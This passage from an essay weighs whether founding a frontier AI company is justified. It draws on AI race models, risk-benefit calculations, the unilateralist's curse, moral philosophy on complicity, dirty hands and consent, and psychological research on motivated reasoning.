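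An extra team can make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams have a reason to take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 3% risk with two teams and about 1.3% with five. This supports a founder's decision to build only if skill matters much more than haste and companies know little about each other's progress. The second condition looks doubtful, because AI companies publish their models' test results and hire each other's staff.

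A more recent model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), is closer to the present situation. Its companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making their AI more capable. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main example, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The number of companies doesn't change the total danger at any given speed, so the increase comes entirely from going faster.

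Gan took the 75% figure from another group's worked example and fitted the model so that three companies would race at the assumed speed, so we should not read these numbers as forecasts, but their pattern is useful. The third company adds 22 points of risk and the fourth only 6, because by then everyone is going as fast as possible. "The race was already on" is therefore a better excuse for a late entrant than for an early one. Gan also found that when one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, which limits what a founder can achieve by setting a good example. The industry would gain much more safety if the same rule applied to everyone.

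Competition need not lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that would both lose all their future profits in a disaster. When neither is ahead, both pause if their technology is only a little beyond what safety research can handle, and both race if it is far beyond. Two purely selfish companies may therefore be cautious for a while, and a founder's entry would do the most harm if it pushed the industry past the point where that caution ends.

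*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from real people playing a game. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A new company usually starts behind, and if it does well it puts an older company behind, so both have a reason to take more risk. But nobody in the experiment was risking human extinction, and the heads of AI companies might be more careful.

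### Accepting the risk for the benefits

So far we have assumed that a founder wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe. A founder might instead accept a higher risk because of what AI could do for people if it goes well. This reasoning applies even if nobody else is building AI.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how much risk a society should take in exchange for faster growth. He supposed that using advanced AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of annual consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop using it immediately.

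As people become richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money, so at some point they should stop using the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (economists call this log utility), people should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times richer and will have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead has a ceiling that people approach fairly quickly, they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. Jones describes the annual risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the large difference between the results matters more than the exact figures.

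The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives. In a second model, Jones treated extinction as a single gamble at the start and asked how much risk would be acceptable if AI raised growth to 10%. Assuming wellbeing quickly approaches a ceiling as people get richer, the acceptable risk was 4.9%. It rose to 29% if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for an average of 200 years instead of 100. Extra money adds less to wellbeing as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

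Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree. Someone who thinks extinction is worse, because it also prevents all future generations from living, should generally accept less risk than these figures suggest.

Bostrom, who had done much to make people worry about AI, reached an even more striking result by considering only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so that they could expect to live for another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

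(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

It also depends on leaving out future generations. Suppose we count them, and that without superintelligence they would live 100 times as many years in total as everyone alive today has left. If superintelligence would give them nothing extra, the limit falls from 97% to about 25%, or to about 3% if they would live 1,000 times as many years. Future people might well benefit from superintelligence too, which would raise these limits. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it could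 be part of a more plausible view.

The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but we could also wait until it is safer. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year, his formula gives an ideal delay of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the ideal delay is about nine years. He suspects that safety research will be most productive once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

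In the earlier example, a founder who added 5 points of risk elsewhere raised the total from 20% to 21.25%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today could still expect to live longer if the founder also brought superintelligence forward by more than about eight months. A founder could therefore fail the net-risk test and sincerely believe that building was worth it. But they would then have to tell the public that they were making a catastrophe more likely in return for earlier benefits, which is much less reassuring than saying that they were making it less likely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for moving faster abhorrent in present circumstances, although he admires Bostrom and has been strongly influenced by him.

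Founders may also accept a risk that is bad for humanity because taking it is good for them. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. This person cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their own career. By their own values, the expected loss from going ahead is less than a tenth of a career, while they might lose much more by calling off the project. Almost all the people who would die in a catastrophe are strangers to them, so those deaths count for little in the decision.

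If this person also believes that someone else would deploy a similar model anyway, the downside of going ahead looks even smaller. So the counterfactual argument can appeal to someone who has no plan to be safer than anyone else, and a founder who uses it may be thinking about net risk or just about their career. To tell which, we can ask whether the founder has estimated how much they speed up their rivals, since this matters a great deal for net risk and hardly at all for a career.

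Grace's example does not require anyone to be unusually selfish. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. An individual will otherwise die within decades and may gamble on AGI to avoid that, while humanity might survive for a very long time without taking the gamble.

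### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every potential founder is unselfish and wants only to reduce the risk, there is a reason to distrust the ones who go ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who can each take some action alone, and who will each do so if they think it would benefit the world. Each person's estimate of the benefit contains random error. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates the benefit by enough.

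Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person's estimate is V plus an error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. Someone correctly holds back when their error is too small to make the action look good, which has a probability of F(−V). If the N people judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

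1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that building does about as much harm as a typical error in judging it (one standard deviation), and that these errors follow a bell curve. A single potential founder would then go ahead 16% of the time. With four potential founders, at least one would go ahead about half the time. With ten, this rises to 82%, and with twenty, to 97%.

The person who goes ahead may be as intelligent and well-meaning as everyone else, but the most hopeful of ten people will, on average, overestimate the value of building by about one and a half standard deviations. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, because every other potential buyer thought the item was worth less.

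Self-interest makes the problem worse. If the prospect of wealth and status makes everyone half a standard deviation more hopeful, each potential founder has a 31% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 98%. A fairly small bias in each person then makes the harmful outcome almost certain.

People who understand the curse can correct for it by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when two people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit appears to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. If a founder expects building to reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, and knows that many others considered the same opportunity and declined, the expected benefit is probably too small.

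AI founders do not fully fit this model. Their errors are not independent, since many of them read the same books and talked to the same people. If they all made exactly the same error, having ten founders instead of one would not make it more likely that someone goes ahead. The original model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, whereas founders usually claim that they would be safer than others. Some may be right, but founders can also misjudge how careful they are, and we hear the claim from those who thought most highly of themselves.

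The curse can also block a beneficial pause in AI development. If every company must agree to the pause, one company that underestimates its benefits can prevent it. Suppose the pause's true benefit equals one standard deviation of the companies' errors in judging it. With ten companies, the chance that at least one refuses is again 82%. Each additional company therefore raises the risk of a harmful refusal as well as the risk that someone builds when they should not.

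*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without the group's approval has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues take this possibility seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most people with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that more independence helped. I don't think these past benefits reassure us much about existential risk. A society can benefit from many independent experiments if it survives the bad ones and learns from them, but it would not survive an existential catastrophe.

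One solution they suggest is for everyone able to act to hold a vote, or to imagine how it would turn out. But they note that this might leave out people who could have acquired the means to act but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the heads of today's AI companies would have this defect.

### People who shared the worry and declined

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known example of someone who set out to build advanced AI and then changed his mind. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aimed to hasten the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. Its founders assumed that such an AI would also be more moral than people,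 so they saw no need to make it safe.

When Yudkowsky first looked into how to give an AI good values, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI says it turned to this problem, now known as alignment, around 2003. It became a leading source of warnings about AI and now argues that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment.

The reversal is good evidence that Yudkowsky believed what he said, because he abandoned the purpose for which he had founded his organisation. But reversing was much easier for him than it would be for the head of a large AI company, because the institute was only about three years old and, as a nonprofit, had no shareholders.

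Someone with MIRI's views would also have reason not to build, even if they accepted that others would go ahead. Suppose they think the risk is 95% if others build alone and 93% if a careful founder's system decides the outcome. If the founder has a 25% chance of deciding it, building makes things worse once it adds more than about 0.7 points of risk in the other 75% of cases. In the earlier example the limit was 3.3 points, although the overall danger was far lower. MIRI and the founders therefore differ in how much they think a careful company can achieve, as well as in how frightened they are.

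The unilateralist's curse suggests that the advice Yudkowsky and Soares say they gave Altman, Musk and Amodei should have made all three more cautious, since it came from people who shared their worry and had thought about it for years. But MIRI's staff are unusually pessimistic, so a founder could not tell from their advice alone what most people who shared the worry thought. A founder who wanted to correct for the curse would have needed to ask a wider group, including people who took the danger seriously and could have joined or started an AI company but had decided not to.

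## Deciding whether a good calculation makes building permissible

Suppose a founder honestly calculates, as in the earlier example, that building would lower the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19%. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, would say that the founder may build and probably should. But the founder would personally create a 2.5% chance of killing everyone (25% × 10%), while the chance that somebody else does so would fall from 20% to 16.5%. Many other philosophers think it also matters who does the killing and whether the people at risk had any say.

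### George and the keener rival

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Williams (1973) described George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue without George, and that the job will go to someone with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster.

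Utilitarians, who are consequentialists concerned with people's happiness, would tell George to accept. They hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea that Williams called negative responsibility. Williams thought their answer was wrong because George would have to treat his opposition to these weapons, which might be central to his life, as one preference among many, to be dropped whenever a stranger's enthusiasm changed the calculation. He considered this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Williams did not base this objection on how bad George would feel, since a utilitarian could dismiss those feelings as irrational if taking the job really were right.

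Williams thought it might sometimes be right to take part in something terrible. In his other example, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that this was obvious.

An AI founder faces stakes more like Jim's, but Jim knew what would happen if he refused, and the villagers were begging him to accept. The founder can only estimate what would happen, and nobody has begged the founder to build. The founder's position is also weaker than George's in one respect, because George would fill a post that somebody was going to fill anyway, whereas a founder opens another laboratory.

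The integrity objection has a serious limit, however, because many founders had wanted to build AI for years, so building it does not betray their deepest commitments. The objection applies much better to a job applicant who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but is urged by a recruiter to take the post before someone less careful does. It would be odd if the whole moral case against building applied only to people who were reluctant to build.

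Williams admitted that examples like George's arbitrarily restrict the options. Real founders could usually have done safety research elsewhere or campaigned for regulation, and they should have compared building with these alternatives as well as with doing nothing. Williams also remarked that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, like most people who use the phrase.

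### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The older chemist's argument is common. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noted that it would also excuse a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody else will always take such jobs. But he was a consequentialist himself, and thought the argument was hard to refute on consequentialist grounds.

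Some people who think they make no difference are making a small one. Glover distinguished absolute thresholds from discrimination thresholds. An election has an absolute threshold, because a single vote either changes the winner or has no effect on who wins. In a power shortage, one household's heater might prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. That harm is real but too small for anyone to notice, so it falls below a discrimination threshold.

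To show why these small harms count, Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Glover concluded that if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, we should count each act as causing a hundredth of it.

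Suppose that 100 decisions to found, fund or join AI companies each raise the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody could detect the effect of any one decision. Together they add one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people, so each decision accounts for 800,000. A founder who says "my company is too small to matter" is therefore making the same mistake as the bandits, treating a harm too small to detect as no harm at all.

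The weapons scientist has a better excuse, because someone else would do all the same harm. Glover replied that the scientist should also consider the side effects of taking the job. Scientists who refuse can look for useful research instead, and they can campaign against weapons work without looking like hypocrites. Their refusal may also make that work slightly less respectable among colleagues. If they take the job and secretly work slowly, they may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of their lives.

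Side effects can also feed on themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A respected researcher who starts an AI company may attract investors and imitators, who then draw in more people. Spirals are easy to leave out of a calculation because nobody knows in advance when one will begin or how fast it will grow.

Glover thought the excuse could sometimes hold despite side effects. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job, since few people would notice a refusal. He thought someone as eminent as Bertrand Russell could have far more influence by refusing. Well-known founders are closer to Russell's position, although their fame could also help them spread good safety practices if they build.

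Glover accepted the excuse when it passed all these checks. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that people who put their own purity first may leave others to suffer the consequences. We can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think they made the wrong choice.

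### Complicity and dirty hands

Glover's argument concerns what difference a person makes, but the philosopher Christopher Kutz denied that blame depends on this. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz began with the common assumptions that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it and only if I could have controlled it. If both are true, a group can do terrible damage for which no member is accountable, because each can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argued instead that people are accountable for what they take part in, whether or not they changed the result.

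This matters most for employees. An engineer at an AI company knowingly contributes to a joint project, and is accountable even if the company would otherwise have hired someone else. Kutz's argument less clearly makes one company accountable for what another does, since rivals compete and have no shared plan.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, kept the causal link but argued that complicity comes in degrees. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

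blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily and knew that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is not responsible and so bears no blame. Founders who warned of extinction before they built the technology can hardly claim they didn't know the danger, and nobody forced them to start a company.

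Suppose rivals are acting wrongly by racing, and a founder speeds them up a little. If we score each factor from 0 to 1, we might give responsibility and badness a 1 and contribution 0.1. The founder's blame is then 0.1 if the founder does not share the rivals' purpose at all, but 0.6 if shared purpose scores 0.5. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how a founder who also wants to win the race for its own sake can be much more to blame than a reluctant founder who speeds rivals up by the same amount.

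An accomplice may still be doing the right thing. Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself, but can be right overall if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. This condition is hard for a founder to meet, because they would have to show that they could not have done as much good without building.

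Calling founders accomplices also understates their responsibility. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a later summary by Lepora and Goodin, distinguishes accomplices from co-principals, who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. Founders may be accomplices to their rivals' racing, but they are principals in whatever their own systems do. In this they differ from Schindler, who did not start a war of his own in the hope of fighting it more humanely.

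Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, considered leaders who do wrong for good reasons. He imagined a politician who has campaigned against torture and believes that it is always wrong. Soon after taking office, the politician orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are due to explode within a day. Walzer thought that the order could be right and still leave the politician guilty of a moral crime. This is the problem of "dirty hands". A moral politician admits the guilt, which someone who was only a politician would deny.

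Walzer distrusted leaders who anguish over sending others to their deaths, because they alone decide how much they suffer for it. He preferred the example of people who break a law for reasons of conscience and accept the punishment, though he conceded that there is rarely anyone to punish a politician. By this standard, founders who tell interviewers that they lie awake worrying fall short, because no one else decides what they suffer. They would come closer to meeting it by accepting legal liability or giving outside inspectors the power to halt their work.

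Founders also have less claim to this defence than Walzer's politician, because he was elected to an office that made him responsible for the emergency and they were not. Walzer thought that most people probably have a right to avoid positions that might force them to do terrible things, and that we reasonably fear those who daily seek the power to put others in danger.

### Risking people's lives without asking them

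Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks you and your two closest relatives whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would refuse. Häggström contrasts the driver, who at least asked, with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about Amodei, who wants to arm democracies with AI although their citizens have not agreed to the danger.

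Founders could not solve the problem of consent by asking everyone individually. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If we applied that rule to AI, any one person could stop it, and the rule would also have stopped many projects that made the world richer. Häggström accepts this objection, so he asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

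People would also have to know what they were consenting to. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development as a whole leads to extinction. If companies instead accepted 2% for each new model, and these risks were independent, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release.

Founders can reply that others are already imposing the risk. If building lowers everyone's chance of dying from 20% to 19%, everyone seems to have a reason to agree to it. The reply is strong because extinction threatens everybody, so nobody has to be sacrificed to protect the rest. But the founder is using their own estimate to decide what the public would accept, and patients may refuse even an operation that their surgeon rightly expects to help them. Every company can also say the same about its competitors, and if they all do, the public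 faces a danger that none of them admits to imposing.

Another reply is that people will also die if founders abstain, from diseases that advanced AI might have cured or other catastrophes it might have prevented. Aaronson would accept some risk for this reason. But this reply undermines the first one. If others would build the technology just as soon, patients would get their cures without the founder's help. If the founder's absence would delay the cures by years, it would probably delay the danger as well. We also would not normally let a researcher expose a whole town to a possibly lethal treatment without asking the residents, even if patients elsewhere were dying for lack of it.

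Founders can also point out that successful AI could help the same people it endangers, unlike a factory that poisons its neighbours to enrich distant shareholders. This makes the gamble fairer, but everyone in the taxi would have arrived five minutes earlier too, and they were still entitled to refuse. People also disagree about how much risk the benefits are worth. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 10% risk for a cure, while the parents of healthy children might accept almost none. A founder who settles on a figure makes that choice for everyone, and usually stands to gain far more money than most of them.

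Building a technology without everyone's consent doesn't by itself make it wrong, since nobody obtained unanimous consent for cars either. But legislators whom voters can remove set speed limits, license drivers and require insurance. Founders can also submit to rules made by people who answer to the public, even though they can't give everyone a veto.

### What founders would have to do

These views lead to different conditions for a founder whose calculation comes out well:

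| What matters | Openness about the danger | When to stop | Binding rules on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | Only if it improves the outcome | When building no longer lowers the risk | Support them if they would lower the risk |
| Integrity | Not required | When the work betrays the founder's deepest convictions | Not required |
| Complicity | Founders owe a justification for their part | When there is a less harmful way to do the same good | Support them if they are that less harmful way |
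| Dirty hands | Founders must admit the wrong publicly | When the emergency that justified it is over | Others should be able to set a penalty |
| Consent | People need it in order to decide | When the public refuses | Required, through a democratic process |

The views differ most on openness. Glover considered the objection that his reasoning would lead to disaster if everybody adopted it, because most people calculate carelessly and tend to favour themselves. He replied that someone can consistently hold a morality that tells them to practise it in secret. A founder who cares only about outcomes could therefore hide the danger from the public if frankness seemed likely to make things worse. Such a founder's principles may also permit misleading anyone who relies on their account of the calculation.

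Stopping points matter on all these views, because the case for building depends on facts that can change. Someone who joins only to keep a dangerous rival from winning should leave once that rival is out of the race, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the atomic bomb project. If founders say in advance what would make them stop, others can check whether they have reached that point.

A binding rule that effectively restrained every company would remove the excuse that others would build the technology anyway, so founders who believe their own argument should want one. They may reasonably oppose a badly written law, but if they oppose every law that would also restrain their rivals, they are helping to sustain the race they use to justify themselves.

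## Checking for motivated reasoning

Nobody can measure most of the numbers in the net-risk test, such as how much safer a founder's system would be than a rival's. A founder who wants to build could therefore skew each estimate slightly in their own favour without noticing. Checking their sincerity or their arithmetic would not reveal this bias.

### How people come to believe what they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed a large body of psychological research and concluded that people come to believe what they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a neutral observer.

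Motivated reasoning biases which memories and ideas people look for. Students who want to succeed at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and may come up with a theory of why their personality suits academic work. The memories are real and the theory may be sensible, but the students don't realise that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

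People often abandon a welcome conclusion when the arguments against it are strong, so motivated reasoning affects beliefs most where the evidence is thin. A founder could hardly believe that no other company is building AI, but could easily believe that the others are careless or would have moved just as fast without the founder's company.

Motivated reasoners, unlike liars, believe what they say. People who make honest mistakes do too, but their errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while motivated errors lean towards what the person wants. Suppose a founder makes ten independent predictions about how dangerous new models will be, and nine turn out to be too optimistic. If honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, nine or more would be too optimistic only about 1% of the time. A generally optimistic person would show the same pattern, however, so we should also check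 whether the founder is just as optimistic about rivals' models.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe how regulators who look only for lies can miss unconscious bias. In hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a "smoking gun", such as an email proving that an accounting firm had knowingly gone easy on a client that also bought its consulting services. The industry's lobbyists replied that nobody had evidence of a single tainted audit. But auditors who don't know they are biased have no corrupt plan to put in an email. One representative of the profession may well have been sincere when he told the commission, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

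A founder's assurance that money doesn't affect their judgement is weak evidence. A private note about money, like those Greg Brockman kept at OpenAI, can show that a founder had a motive, but not that the motive changed what the founder believed.

Psychologists argued for years about whether motivated reasoning existed. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed. A founder who has succeeded at everything so far has reason to expect to succeed again, whether or not they want to believe it.

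### Experiments that give people a side

Researchers can get round this problem by assigning people an interest at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), and Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describes the design. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each participant guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded, and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes of delay cost them both money. Some participants learned before reading the testimony whether they would represent the motorcyclist or the driver, while others learned only after making their guesses.

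Participants who wanted the bonus should have ignored their role when guessing. But those who knew their side in advance tended to interpret the case in its favour, and they failed to settle more often. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) puts the effect on the 94 participants' estimates at about one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. They too found fewer settlements when people knew their roles in advance, but the average effect on estimates was only about half as big as in the original. They considered the replication a success, although one of their statistical analyses favoured the view that knowing one's role makes no difference. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the original result than about its size.

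Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same bias outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers assigned 473 debaters at random to argue for or against motions on topics such as freedom of movement in the European Union. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely relevant factual claims were to be true, and accurate answers improved their chances of winning a cash prize.

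The two sides' answers already differed by about 7 percentage points, each side leaning towards the facts that helped it. They also differed by about 6 points on each side's chances of winning in the other rooms, where a debater's own skill could make no difference. The researchers found no clear effect at this stage on how debaters divided money between charities. Neither raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 nor an hour of debate clearly changed the bias, although debaters could list more arguments for the other side after debating. Experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts as others, but just as biased about which side would win.

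Unlike these debaters, founders choose their side. But they then argue for it to investors, recruits and officials for years, and the debaters needed only 15 minutes to start believing theirs. Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also scored higher. If believing a pitch makes it more persuasive, the founders who raise the most money may be both unusually sincere and unusually biased.

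The effects in the debating study were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps partly because journals prefer striking results. A small bias can still matter when a decision is close. In the earlier net-risk example, building stopped helping if the danger of the founder's own system was 14% instead of 10%. We can't apply the debaters' 7 points directly to such a figure, because most of their answers concerned factual claims they considered about 50% likely.

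Professionals seem to have the same problem. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which the rules did not settle how a company should present its accounts. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

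The auditors' imagined employer mattered even though they had no real client, had no money at stake, and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The evidence is not very strong, however, because the difference in approvals was only just statistically significant, and a similar difference in how the auditors valued the companies' accounts was not significant.

Moore and his co-authors also ran experiments in which people advised a buyer or seller and then privately estimated what a company was worth. The researchers paid participants for matching the valuation of independent experts, but the participants' estimates still leaned towards the side they had advised.

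*Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2025) followed the basic structure of a well-known 2015 study of self-serving beliefs with a larger sample, but did not reproduce its main findings. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the opposite way. People don't always believe what suits them, so a founder's incentives are a reason to look for bias but don't prove it is there.

Founders have a much bigger incentive to be accurate than a €50 prize, since they would die in a catastrophe too. But people sometimes fool themselves about dangers to their own lives. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, give the example of Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. A founder who thinks rivals will build AI anyway also has less reason to estimate the danger carefully, because they expect to face most of it whatever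 they decide.

### Why a worker might believe a dangerous job is safe

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens showed how someone could benefit from a false belief about danger. They assumed that people care about how their beliefs make them feel as well as what happens to them. They also assumed that people have some control over their beliefs, for example by choosing which information to pay attention to, and that beliefs tend to persist once formed.

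Suppose a worker takes a dangerous job for two years. The chance of an accident is 5% a year, and an accident would cost the worker $100,000. At the start of the second year, the worker can pay $2,000 for safety equipment that removes the danger. The equipment prevents an expected loss of $5,000, so buying it leaves the worker $3,000 better off. But the worker will buy it only if they think the risk is at least 2%, because 2% of $100,000 is $2,000.

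The worker also has to live with their belief during the first year, and fear is unpleasant. The table adds the cost of this fear to the $3,000 that the worker loses by not buying the equipment:

| Worker's belief about the risk | Buys the equipment? | Total cost if each point of believed risk causes $1,000 of fear | Total cost if it causes $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the truth) | Yes | $5,000 | $10,000 |
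| 2% | Yes | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 0% | No | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A worker who minds fear only moderately is best off wrongly believing that the risk is 2%, which is just high enough to make them buy the equipment. A worker who minds fear twice as much is best off wrongly believing that the job is perfectly safe, and so doesn't buy the equipment.

For a founder, the equivalent of the safety equipment might be a long and expensive pause. AI founders don't usually claim that the risk is zero, and they may not need to, because people admire them for taking it seriously. They can be comfortable with any belief that doesn't oblige them to stop. A founder who says that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity may therefore still be biased about whether their own company makes that more likely.

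Akerlof and Dickens concluded from their model that if the law required every worker to have safety equipment, the more fearful worker could go on believing the job was safe and still be protected. That worker would be $3,000 better off. Similarly, a rule that someone else enforces can protect the public from founders who have talked themselves out of worrying, whereas a voluntary promise depends on the founder noticing the danger.

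### How denial spreads in a group

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou found that one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others when people in denial harm those around them. The more harm your colleagues are going to do, the more painful it is to admit it.

In a simplified version, five colleagues receive strong evidence that their safety plan won't work. Each one who ignores the evidence and carries on will cause 3 units of harm to each of the others. Someone who accepts the evidence feels dread equal to half the harm they expect from their colleagues. Someone who ignores the evidence feels no dread but loses 5 units through their own mistakes.

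| Colleagues ignoring the evidence | Harm they will cause you | Your dread if you face the facts | Cost of ignoring them | Your easier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Face the facts |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Face the facts |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | Face the facts |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 5 | Ignore them |

Whether everyone in a company starts out facing the facts or ignoring them, nobody has a reason to change alone, although people who are all ignoring the facts would be better off if they changed together. Two companies with the same kinds of people and the same evidence could therefore end up with opposite beliefs.

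The effect reverses when a colleague's denial benefits you. If the colleague keeps working hard on a disappointing project and you share the proceeds, the bad news is less frightening and easier to accept.

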